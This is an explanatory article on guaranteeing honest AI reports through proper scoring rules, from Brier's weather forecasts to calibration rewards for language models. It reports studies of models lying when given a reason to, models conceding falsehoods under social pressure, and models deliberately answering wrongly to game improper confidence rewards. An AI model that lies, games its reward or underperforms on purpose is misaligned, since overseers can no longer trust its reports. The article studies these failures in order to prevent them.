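# Guaranteeing honest AI reports through incentive design and proper scoring rules

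## What would it mean to guarantee that an AI reports honestly?

An AI system reports honestly when what it states matches what it believes. Developers want this from systems that answer questions or forecast events, because such systems may know things their users cannot check. One approach is to train the system on an objective under which it can expect the highest score by reporting its beliefs. The tools come mostly from statistics and economics, where researchers have studied since the 1950s how to pay forecasters and experts for candid advice. The best known is the proper scoring rule, a formula that compares a stated probability with what later happened and gives forecasters their best expected score when they state the probability they believe.

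Guaranteeing that an AI reports honestly here means proving mathematically that, under stated assumptions, no other report has a higher expected reward than the honest one. How far such a proof applies to an AI depends on what counts as belief and reward in a machine.

### Honest reports and truthful reports

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for standards on what AI systems may say, distinguishes truthfulness from honesty. A system is truthful if everything it states is true, and honest if it believes everything it states. An honest system therefore states a falsehood only when it believes that falsehood.

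*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates sincere error with a football referee who must decide whether a player is offside and relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When the linesmen are wrong and the referee believes them, his call is false but honest. If we change the example so that the referee has taken a bribe, he can also tell a lie that happens to be true. He believes the attacker was onside but calls offside anyway, and the video then shows that the attacker was offside by a few centimetres. His call was true even though he was lying, so a check against the facts would pass him and fail the sincere referee.

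Meteorologists make the same distinction. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, used "consistency" for the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgment, and "quality" for the match between forecasts and the weather.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy and honesty separately in language models. It first put a model in a situation that gave it a reason to state a falsehood, such as drafting a press statement. It then asked the model about the same fact several times in neutral terms, took a consistent answer as the model's belief, and counted a lie whenever the earlier statement contradicted that belief. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Newer systems have replaced all of these models, so the figures don't show how often current models lie.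 They do show that accuracy and honesty can move in opposite directions, which makes a test of factual knowledge a poor substitute for a test of honesty.

Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness to honesty as a public standard because an evaluator can compare a statement with the world without any theory of machine belief. They also noted that if training rewards both honesty and some convenient falsehood, a system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood, which they called "strategic delusion." The argument for aiming at honesty is that a system can always report its best guess but may have no way to know the truth. Friedl and colleagues also prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable and well-informed system's honest answers are true.

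Honesty takes a slightly different form when the report is a probability. If a system's credences (the probabilities it assigns to statements) are 60% for sunshine, 20% for rain and 20% for fog, its honest one-word answer is "sunshine", but an honest probability report gives all three numbers.

### What it takes for a model to have beliefs

None of these definitions applies to a system without beliefs. Theorists usually deal with this by assumption. For example, *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) states in a footnote that one can ascribe explicit beliefs to the model.

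Some researchers reject the assumption because, on their view, a language model only predicts the next piece of text and so does not know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses the goal of training with how the model achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in many areas because doing so helped them reproduce. A model might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model does, and propose four conditions that an internal state should meet, to some degree, before anyone treats it as a belief. It should be accurate, cohere with the model's other such states, work in a uniform way across subjects, and be used by the model in producing its output.

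Philosophers known as interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational believer predicts its actions well enough, a test that doesn't require examining its internals. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests the predictive part of that claim. The study used 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, playing the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, Smolin and Wilder asked a model for 16 different outputs, some of them probabilities and others decisions, such as whether to accept a bet at given odds. They then used one group of answers to infer a single number for the model's degree of belief in that case, and used that number to predict the remaining answers. For highly capable models, the predictions put the actual answers in the right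 order in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons. Weaker models were much less predictable.

This is fairly good evidence that, in those settings, one credence per question is a usable summary of how a capable model behaves. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that it leaves the philosophical question open.

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) give a reason for caution in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* They tried to argue 16 models out of five propositions that a person would hardly abandon, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Earth is not flat. Their challenges relied on social pressure and general scepticism, without specific evidence against the propositions. Two models accepted Barcelona as the capital of Spain after the user appealed to friendship and trust. Some models from February 2026 held out longer than their October 2025 predecessors, but the researchers found no proposition that withstood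 every line of challenge.

The two findings are compatible, because a model can act on one consistent credence within a single prompt and on a different one after a long argument. Smolin and Wilder themselves observed that beliefs shift as a model reasons. Some models may also have conceded without changing their underlying belief, which would make the concession dishonest. We cannot tell from the dialogues which explanation is correct. A theorem about incentives requires only that the model have a credence when it reports, so shifting beliefs do not invalidate it. They do make it less useful, since a model that yields to flattery could honestly report a belief that nobody should rely on.

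### Rewarding a belief that nobody can see

Even if a model has beliefs, its trainers cannot look them up. Friedl and colleagues therefore define training so that the reward can depend only on what developers observe, which excludes the beliefs of an uninterpretable system. Under this definition, developers cannot simply reward a model whenever its report matches its belief. Researchers have tried to solve this problem with probes, which are small separate models meant to decode beliefs from a language model's internal activity. Herrmann and Levinstein judged in 2024 that existing probes had failed because they targeted the wrong thing.

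Trainers see the AI's report, and for some questions they later learn the answer. Incentive design relies on the fact that a reward computed from the report and the answer can favour the report that matches the AI's belief, even though trainers can't see that belief.

In the referee example, an infallible video review checks every call after the match, and the referee earns one point for each correct call. After the linesmen's signal, he is 99% sure that the player was offside. His *expected reward* for a call is the average of its possible rewards, each weighted by his credence that he will receive it. Calling offside has an expected reward of 0.99 points, and calling onside has an expected reward of 0.01. The *optimum* is the choice with the highest expected reward, which here is the call he believes to be right. The reviewers don't need to know what he believes, but they do have to assume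 that he wants only points, which is false if he has been bribed.

If the referee earns one point for each correct call, he will report his best guess, but he will make the same call whether he is 51% or 99% confident. To learn how confident he is, the reviewers must ask for a probability and score it with a proper scoring rule.

When nobody ever learns the right answer and each reporter's reward depends on what the others say, the relevant notion is an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each participant, from which nobody can gain by departing alone. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) designed a scheme of this type for people who rate products and vendors. It converts each rating into a prediction of another rater's report and scores the prediction, and honest rating by everybody is an equilibrium. This guarantee is weaker than one that holds whatever other people do. Honesty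 is a rater's best strategy when the other raters are honest, but the proof doesn't cover a group whose members have come to report in some other way.

### From weather forecasters to question-answering machines

The idea began in weather forecasting. Brier (1950), who worked at the United States Weather Bureau, observed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that forecasters could end up "hedging" or "playing the system". They would announce something other than what they expected, because it was often easier to work out how a forecast would affect the verification score than to predict the weather. He wanted a score that would not influence forecasters in any undesirable way, and he found one for forecasts stated as probabilities.

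Brier's worked example has ten forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. On a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible), the forecasts scored 0.19, while a forecaster who said "30%" every time would have scored 0.42. The bureau had already tried the score for several months on experimental rain forecasts. Some people objected at first, and Brier attributed most of the objections to misunderstanding, or to disappointment at how seldom anyone could predict rain with confidence.

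In a 1956 paper, John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, considered how someone buying a forecast could get an honest one. In a later letter about the paper, McCarthy (1981) explained that the buyer must first pay the weatherman in a way that leads him to give his actual subjective probabilities, and then get him to carry out the experiments the buyer would choose if the buyer faced the weatherman's costs. McCarthy's solution amounted to selling the weatherman the business whose profits depended on the weather, together with a fair side bet on the weather itself. Statisticians developed the mathematics further, and *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (Hendrickson and Buehler, 1971) generalised his description of the payment rules that elicit honest probabilities.

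The application to AI grew out of proposals for an "oracle", a system that answers questions or makes forecasts and does not pursue goals of its own. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that proper scoring rules could serve as the objective for such a system, then examine what goes wrong when a forecast influences the event it predicts. The hope is the same as Brier's, but here the forecaster may have more expertise than anyone who reads its forecasts.

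### Two kinds of guarantee

McCarthy's letter also describes the main alternative to incentives, using the example of an owner and a contractor. If the owner can specify the work completely and verify that the contractor did it, the owner simply pays for it. If the owner does not know what options the contractor has and cannot tell whether he kept his word, the owner has to rely on the contractor's motives.

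An *incentive guarantee* for an AI is a proof that honest reporting earns the highest expected reward under stated assumptions. The proof is about the reward, so it can be completed before anyone builds the system. A *verification guarantee* is a proof or check that a given trained system, or a given answer, has the required property. A tool that reliably compared a model's statements with its internal beliefs would guarantee honesty in this sense. A program that checks each step of a mathematical proof guarantees that the proof is correct, whatever the model that wrote it believes.

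Evans and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to verify honesty in an arbitrary system. A developer who wanted a system to be free to lie could make it as hard to interpret as possible, and training might also make it harder to interpret without anyone intending it. Responsibility can also be hard to assign in a network of systems, much as a company can mislead the public through a spokesperson who believes what she says. The researchers thought it more promising to certify only types of system whose honesty is comparatively easy to establish.

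Incentive guarantees avoid these obstacles because they don't require access to the system's internals, but all such schemes share a different weakness.

### The best reporter and the trained one

An incentive theorem describes a reporter that maximises its expected reward. Economists can often assume such a reporter. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, a bidder does best to bid what the object is worth to him, because he already wants the object and will receive it if he wins. Friedl and colleagues point out that AI training can't start from fixed wants like the bidder's, because it has to shape whatever wants the system will have.

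Herrmann and Levinstein note that one can promise a language model money according to its forecasting score, but it cannot collect the money and might not care about it. Promising a finished model a payment therefore does not restore the parallel. The score affects the model through the *training objective*, the quantity that the training algorithm is designed to increase. The algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters step by step so that higher-scoring outputs become more likely. This produces some model that scored well on the training data. Once the model is in use, its answers generally bring it no reward, and they depend on the habits it acquired in training.

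An AI can get the best possible score in training without being honest, even if honest reporting would get the same score. Suppose a school trains referees only on matches in which the linesmen made no mistakes. One referee calls what he believes he saw, and another repeats the linesmen's signal even when he believes it is wrong. Both graduate with full marks, but only the first will be honest when a linesman makes a mistake. Friedl and colleagues prove a result of this sort for questions whose answers the trainers cannot check.

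An incentive theorem therefore guarantees an honest AI only if we also assume that training produces a reporter close to the optimum, and that this reporter keeps reporting its beliefs when the questions differ from those in its training data.

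## How does a proper scoring rule make honesty the best policy?

Training a system to maximise its expected reward is a separate problem from choosing a reward that honest reports maximise. Statisticians solved the second problem for probability forecasts decades ago.

Some papers treat a score as a reward, including *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005). Most recent work treats it as a penalty, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025). The choice makes no difference to the theory.

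A forecaster has credence p and reports q. A scoring rule is *proper* if, whatever p is, no report has a better expected score than q = p. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse expected score.

Under a rule that is proper but not strictly proper, an honest report can tie with dishonest ones. For example, the football referee might report a probability of offside and get one point if the outcome he reported as more likely is correct. If his credence in offside is 0.7, every report above 0.5 has an expected reward of 0.7 points.

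### The Brier score at a credence of 0.7

Suppose a forecaster's credence in rain is 0.7. For a yes-or-no question the Brier score is a cost of (q − y)², where y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. (Brier's own version added the same squared error for "no rain", which is why his scale ran from 0 to 2.) Her expected cost is

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = (q − 0.7)² + 0.21.

The 0.21 is 0.7 × 0.3. It reflects her own uncertainty about the weather and stays the same whatever she reports. The other term is zero only when q = 0.7. Her expected penalty is therefore 0.21 if she reports 0.7, 0.25 if she reports 0.9, and 0.30 if she claims to be certain of rain. For a general credence p, the expected penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest only when q = p, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

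A simpler rule would pay her the probability she gave to the actual outcome, which is q if it rains and 1 − q if it does not. Her expected reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest when q is 1. She expects 0.58 if she honestly reports 0.7 and 0.70 if she claims that rain is certain. Gneiting and Raftery note that this linear score is improper "despite its intuitive appeal."

Under the linear rule, each percentage point she adds to her report gains a fixed amount if it rains and loses the same amount if it stays dry. Rain is more likely, so adding another point always raises her expected score. Under the Brier score, the gain from another point shrinks as her report approaches 1, while the possible loss grows. Weighted by their probabilities, the gain and loss are equal at q = 0.7.

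The linear rule is equivalent to penalizing the forecaster by the absolute difference between q and y. Wang and Yu (2026) state in *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets* that squared error elicits the mean of the quantity being forecast, while absolute error elicits its median. If y is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, its mean is 0.7 but its median is 1. A forecaster who reports 1 under the linear rule is therefore honestly reporting the median rather than the mean.

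Some questions have no suitable scoring rule. Wang and Yu show that no rule can elicit a variance on its own. The variance of y is zero whether the forecaster is certain of rain or certain of dry weather. A rule that rewarded honest variances would therefore have to make zero the best report whether or not it rains, and zero would then be the best report whatever her credence in rain.

### The log score for the same forecast

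The log score can also be written as a loss, equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this is the cross-entropy loss used to train large language models. At a credence of 0.7, the expected loss from reporting q is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q), measured in *nats*, the unit of information for natural logarithms.

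| Report q | Expected Brier cost | Expected log cost (nats) | Expected linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.611 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.765 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 0.294 | 1.389 | 0.696 |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.70 |

Reporting 0.9 costs about 0.154 nats more than reporting 0.7. That difference is

0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1),

the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the report from the credence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is never negative and equals zero only when the distributions are the same, so the log score is strictly proper too.

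Capping the score to avoid the infinite penalty in the last row makes the score improper. Suppose the cap is 3 nats and the forecaster's credence in rain is 0.97. An honest report has an expected penalty of about 0.12 nats. If she reports 1, her penalty is zero when it rains and 3 nats when it doesn't, for an expected penalty of 0.09 nats.

Meteorologists ran into a similar problem with "skill scores", which rescale a forecaster's average score by comparing it with that of a reference forecast, such as the long-run frequency of rain. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although for the Brier score the benefit of hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. A proper score always stays proper if every score is multiplied by the same positive number or if an amount that depends only on the outcome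 is added.

With three or more possible outcomes, the log and Brier scores also differ in how they treat the outcomes that didn't happen. Suppose one forecaster gives 60% to sunshine, 20% to rain and 20% to fog, another gives 60%, 40% and 0%, and the day is sunny. The log score gives them the same score because both gave 60% to sunshine. On Brier's original scale, the first forecaster gets a penalty of 0.24 and the second 0.32.

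McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* proves that the log score is the only proper score that depends solely on the probability given to the actual outcome, and argues for the log score on that basis. Whether this property is an advantage depends on the question. Some atmospheric scientists want a temperature forecast to earn credit for putting high probability close to the true value. The log score does not give this credit, but the *continuous ranked probability score* does. It applies the Brier score to the forecast's implied probability that the temperature will be at or below each possible threshold, then adds up the results.

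### Proper scores as tangent lines

Every proper score comes from a convex curve, one that bends upwards like a hanging chain. The reason is easiest to see if we treat the Brier penalty as a negative reward.

Suppose a graph shows the forecaster's credence in rain, from 0 to 1, along the bottom and her expected reward up the side. A report of 0.9 earns −0.81 if the day is dry and −0.01 if it rains. Someone certain of dry weather expects −0.81 from that report, someone certain of rain expects −0.01, and anyone in between expects an average of the two, weighted by her credence. Each report therefore has its own straight line on the graph, and the line for 0.9 runs from −0.81 at the left edge to −0.01 at the right edge.

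A forecaster with credence p finds p on the horizontal axis and chooses the report whose line is highest there. The highest points form the curve G(p) = −p(1 − p), which is zero at both ends and falls to −0.25 in the middle. The line for 0.9 touches this curve at 0.9 and lies below it everywhere else. At a credence of 0.7, the curve is at −0.21 and the line is at −0.25, so the expected loss from reporting 0.9 instead of 0.7 is 0.04.

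A designer can also start with the curve. Take any smooth convex curve G, draw its tangent at each q, and let the heights of the tangent at the two edges be the rewards for reporting q:

- if the event happens, G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q);
- if it does not, G(q) − qG′(q),

where G′(q) is the slope at q. A convex curve never falls below its tangents. At credence p, the tangent for the honest report reaches the curve and no other tangent is higher, so the rule is proper. If the curve has no straight stretches, each tangent touches it at a single point and the rule is strictly proper. Where the curve has a corner, any line that touches it there without crossing it will do as a tangent.

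The argument also works in reverse, because taking the highest line at each point from any collection of straight lines gives a convex curve, and if the rule is proper, the line for each report q must touch that curve at q. Apart from some technical conditions on infinite scores, proper scoring rules and convex curves are two descriptions of the same thing. The referee's rule corresponds to a V made of two straight pieces, which is why it leaves so many reports tied.

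The result took time to reach this form. McCarthy's 1956 paper characterised proper rules for a finite number of outcomes, although McCarthy later recalled that a colleague named Gleason had found an error in the case where there are only two kinds of weather. The statistician Leonard Savage gave a version in 1971 that he called "figurative". Hendrickson and Buehler extended McCarthy's result to forecasts of continuous quantities, and Gneiting and Raftery proved a simpler and more general theorem that covers all these cases.

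### How the penalty for the same lie varies

Under every strictly proper score, the best report is the reporter's true credence, but the penalties for other reports differ. The more sharply G curves, the faster it rises above its tangents, and the more expected score a misreport loses. With a credence of 0.7, the Brier score penalises reports of 0.5 and 0.9 equally, since both are 0.2 away. The log score penalises 0.9 almost twice as heavily as 0.5.

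The Brier and log scores differ more near certainty. Suppose an engineer is 99% sure that a dam will hold but reports 99.9%, understating the risk of failure tenfold. Her expected Brier penalty rises by only 0.00008, about one five-hundredth of the increase from reporting 90% when she is 70% sure. Her expected log penalty rises by 0.014 nats, about one-eleventh of the corresponding increase.

We can understand these differences by considering the decisions people make with forecasts. In an example from Wang and Yu, someone must choose between riding and walking across a university campus. Riding is worth 4 in any weather. Walking is worth 10 if the day is clear and 2 if it snows, so she should walk if the probability of snow is below 0.75. Suppose she follows the forecast and the forecaster receives the same payoff as she does. If his credence in snow is 0.7, he expects 4.4 if she walks and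 4 if she rides. Reporting 0.9 would lead her to ride and lower his expected payoff by 0.4. Reporting 0.74 would not change his expected payoff, because she would still walk.

This reward is proper but not strictly proper, because it gives the forecaster a reason to be on the correct side of one threshold but no reason to be more precise. As Gneiting and Raftery explain, Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that, under mild continuity conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted combination of such decisions at different thresholds. The score is strictly proper if every range of thresholds has some weight. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score gives a threshold of 99% about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 50%. A developer who wants reliable reports about rare disasters therefore has a reason to prefer the log score.

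The choice of scoring rule also affects which of two imperfect forecasters looks better. Suppose it rains on 70% of days, one forecaster always says 48%, and another always says 90%. The second has the better average Brier score, but the first has the better average log score. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that more data cannot remove such disagreements. They also note that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while Metaculus, a similar site, uses the log score.

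A score can also reward a forecaster for finding things out. Suppose her credence is 0.5 and she could run a test that would move it to either 0.3 or 0.7. The test would lower her expected Brier penalty from 0.25 to 0.21, so it is worth running if the effort of running it amounts to less than 0.04 on the same scale. Wang and Yu report that if the designer knows what the test can reveal and must keep payments within fixed limits, a V-shaped curve with its corner at the starting credence gives the strongest incentive to run it. Such a curve is not strictly convex, so the rule that best motivates her to investigate gives her no reason to report exactly how confident she has become.

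### What the theorem assumes

The proof that honesty is optimal relies on four assumptions:

- Somebody observes the outcome and can compute the score. Nobody can do this for many questions about private experience, or for questions that experts cannot settle.
- The reporter cares only about its expected score. This excludes bribes and other outside stakes, and it also excludes any dislike of risk.
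- The report does not affect the outcome, as a public forecast of a bank run might.
- The reporter's credence is a single probability that obeys the laws of probability, and not a vague range or an inconsistent set of numbers.

Risk aversion is the best understood of these problems, because economists have long paid people in experiments according to proper scores.

### Reporters who dislike risk

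Suppose a forecaster receives 1 − (q − y)² dollars. If she reports 0.5, she gets 75 cents whether or not it rains. If she reports 0.7, she gets 91 cents when it rains and 51 cents when it doesn't. If she dislikes risk, she will give up some expected money for a more even payment, so she moves her report towards 0.5. For example, if the value she places on money grows with its square root and her credence is 0.7, her best report is about 0.65, which is dishonest.

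One fix is to adapt the payment to how she values money. If she values money at its square root, the designer can pay her the square of the amount above. She then values the payment at the original score, so honesty is optimal again. The designer must know how she values money, and even that may not be enough, because some people act as if a 10% chance were larger than it is. Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, shows that a score adapted to such a person's valuation of money elicits these distorted weights, and suggests a way to recover the underlying belief from them.

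Another fix is to pay the forecaster in lottery tickets. She can win only one fixed prize, and her score determines her chance of winning it. With the Brier score and a credence of 0.7, an honest report gives her an overall chance of 79%, a report of 0.9 gives her 75%, and a report of 1 gives her 70%. Since she can't play safe by aiming for a medium-sized prize, her attitude to money no longer affects her report. The method requires only that she prefer a higher overall chance of winning and that she correctly combine the probability of the event with the odds of the lottery, which people may fail to do.

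If the designer knows only that the forecaster's risk aversion is below some limit, it is still possible to limit how far she will misreport. Chambers, Healy and Lambert, in *Dual Scoring*, show how to construct, from any proper score, a rule that keeps the misreport within any chosen margin. They also derive what risk-averse reporters will say under a given rule. For one standard type, whose attitude to a gamble does not depend on wealth, the best report r minimises

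V(r) + D(r, p)/α.

Here V(r) is the payment that a risk-neutral forecaster with credence r would expect, D(r, p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the report r and the true credence p, and α measures risk aversion. With the Brier payment, V is lowest at 0.5, so the first term favours reports near 0.5 and the second favours reports near p. At a credence of 0.7, the best report is about 0.64 if α is 1 and about 0.69 if α is 0.1. For this type of forecaster, cutting every payment to a tenth has the same effect on the report as cutting α to a tenth, so smaller payments reduce the distortion. They also give the forecaster less reason to think carefully.

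The same arithmetic applies to an AI if a developer transforms a score before averaging it. A system trained to maximise the average of 1 − (q − y)² does best by reporting 0.7 when its credence is 0.7. If the developer instead takes the square root of each score before averaging, the optimal report is about 0.65, as it was for the risk-averse forecaster.

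## What happens when language models are trained on proper scores?

Developers first train language models on a proper score, the log score, but then usually switch to another objective. To improve a model's reasoning, they give it questions with known answers and assign each response a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is called reinforcement learning with a binary reward.

### Why right-or-wrong grading teaches guessing

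In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare a model under binary grading to a student taking an exam that gives no marks for a blank. A random guess at a stranger's birthday has an expected score of about 0.003, while "I don't know" scores zero. They prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the test-taker believes. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used binary grading, and on those a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits when it is unsure. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

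Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question, award one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know", and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, the deduction is 9 points. Answering then has an expected score of −1 for a model that is 80% sure and 0.5 for a model that is 95% sure. Whether a model answers reveals only whether its confidence is above or below 90%.

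Asking the model for its confidence doesn't help if the reward stays binary, because a correct answer earns the same reward whatever confidence the model reports.

### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose a method called *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards*, or RLCR. The model reasons about the question and gives an answer, then reasons about how likely that answer is to be right and states a confidence q. Its reward is the binary reward minus the Brier score of the stated confidence:

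- 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right;
- −q² if the answer is wrong.

If the model's credence in its answer is p, its expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero when the stated confidence equals the credence, which leaves an expected score of p². Since p² rises with p, the model also maximizes its expected score by giving the answer it considers most likely. If it gives one answer a credence of 50% and another 30%, its expected score is 0.25 for the first and 0.09 for the second. A deliberately nonsensical answer with a stated confidence of zero scores 0.

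Not every proper score works here. If we replace the Brier score with the log score, an honest model with credence p in its answer has an expected reward of p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). For a 50% answer this is 0.5 − 0.693, or about −0.19. Nonsense with zero confidence gets a reward of 0, so the model does better with an answer that is certainly wrong than with one that has an even chance of being right. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) calculate that this holds whenever the model's credence in its answer is below about 65%.

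Tan and colleagues also show that to avoid the problem, a reward must be proper and must not give a right answer less than a wrong one when the stated confidence is close to zero. RLCR only just satisfies the second condition, because both answers earn 0 at zero confidence. If the developer doubles the weight on the Brier score, a right answer with zero confidence earns −1, and attempting a question lowers the model's expected reward when it is less than 50% sure of the answer.

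### How RLCR performed

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer requires combining facts from more than one paragraph. To create uncertainty, they kept the two relevant paragraphs for a third of the questions, removed one for another third, and removed both for the rest.

The researchers measured calibration by *expected calibration error*. An evaluator sorts the answers into ten bins by stated confidence and finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. The error is the average of these gaps, with more weight given to fuller bins. A model that always says it is 90% sure and is right 60% of the time has an error of 0.30. The researchers then tested the model on six unfamiliar datasets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

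| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on unfamiliar datasets | Calibration error on unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Binary reward, with a second model estimating confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the instruction to think about uncertainty. Adding that instruction to the model trained on the binary reward reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while telling the RLCR model to skip the uncertainty analysis raised its error to just 0.09.

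The results on unfamiliar questions are less impressive. Binary training made calibration worse than in the base model and RLCR made it much better, but RLCR's error of 0.21 still means stated confidence and accuracy differed by about 21 percentage points on average. Damani and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. All six datasets have answer keys, so the results don't cover questions whose answers nobody can check.

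### Do models learn to be wrong on purpose?

Damani and colleagues predicted that a badly chosen score would reward deliberate mistakes, but they did not demonstrate it in models trained for accuracy and calibration together. Tan and colleagues did. They trained the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 under several rewards, with these results on a modified HotpotQA:

| Reward | Credence below which a wrong answer pays better | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions |
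|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | none | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | none | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Binary minus twice the Brier score | 50% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Binary plus log score | 65% | 20.2% | 2.0% |

The order matches the theory. In relative terms, the damage was greatest on hard questions, where giving up could improve the model's score the most. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. When the researchers used the Brier score or the log score alone, with no reward for correct answers, accuracy fell almost to zero.

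The theory did not predict how much each reward would lower accuracy. The reward that included the log score lowered accuracy by only a few points on one set of mathematics problems, but to almost zero on another. Tan and colleagues leave open why the behaviour appears in some cases and not others.

### Repeating and extending the method

Lee and Lee (2026) repeated the comparison in *RL-ARC*, training three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics. RLCR again produced better calibration than the binary reward for all three. On unfamiliar datasets, it reduced calibration error from 0.50 to 0.20 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.48 to 0.22 for Qwen3-8B, and from 0.53 to 0.28 for a version of Llama. The loss of accuracy varied more than the original results suggested. On mathematics, accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points for Qwen3-8B but by 7.4 for the Llama model, from 59.5% to 52.1%.

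Lee and Lee compared RLCR with their own method, which had lower calibration error on all three models. Their method also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning. It penalises that confidence when the answer is wrong, and penalises any gap between it and the model's confidence in its answer when the answer is right. These penalties make the reward improper. If both have a weight of 1, a model that is 70% sure of its answer does best by saying it is about 58% sure. Rewarding understatement may help calibration in practice because trained models tend to be overconfident. But a developer who chooses this method for its lower error no longer has a proof that honest reporting maximises the model's expected reward.

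In another extension, *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers at once, with a confidence for each. The model earns one point for each correct answer, minus the average Brier score of the three confidences. In one example, for a patient with fever who was coughing blood, it gave 40% to tuberculosis, 30% to pneumonia and 30% to bronchitis. If only one answer can be right, the confidences must add up to no more than 100%, as honest reports of coherent credences would anyway.

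On a medical dataset in which several diagnoses can count as correct, the model found an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses per patient. Three separate attempts by a model trained with ordinary RLCR found 0.65 and used more than twice as much text. But the new model's top diagnosis was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the ordinary RLCR model. The new model also gives only part of a probability distribution, because it doesn't assign probabilities to individual answers outside its top three.

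### Models trained on real forecasts

On a yes-or-no forecasting question, the model can report a single probability instead of choosing an answer and then stating its confidence. The developer can therefore use a proper score as the entire reward without giving the model a reason to be wrong on purpose.

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model, each on a different strictly proper score. They used 7,076 questions about news events that had already happened, such as whether a candidate would win an election, and showed the model only articles from before a cutoff date. They then tested the five versions on another 965 questions.

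All five versions had lower Brier scores and calibration errors than the untrained model, but the improvements varied. Training on the log score reduced calibration error from 0.110 to 0.043, and training on the Brier score reduced it to 0.057. A score that gives most of its weight to decision thresholds near 50% reduced it only to 0.095, perhaps because that score barely penalises misreports near 0% or 100%. The main comparison used one training run per score, and some versions wrote about seven times as much text as others during training, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

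The training algorithm can also undo the score's incentive. GRPO, a popular algorithm, samples several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In its standard form, it also divides each score's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model produces two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.9. Under the Brier score, the forecast of 0.9 does better by 0.08 if the event happens and worse by 0.32 if it doesn't, so on average it does worse by 0.04. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two differences the same size, so the algorithm favors the forecast that does better more often. The forecast of 0.9 does better 70% of the time, so the algorithm pushes the model towards overconfidence even though the score is proper. Turtel and colleagues left out the division to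 preserve the scoring rule's incentives, and Tan and colleagues also left it out.

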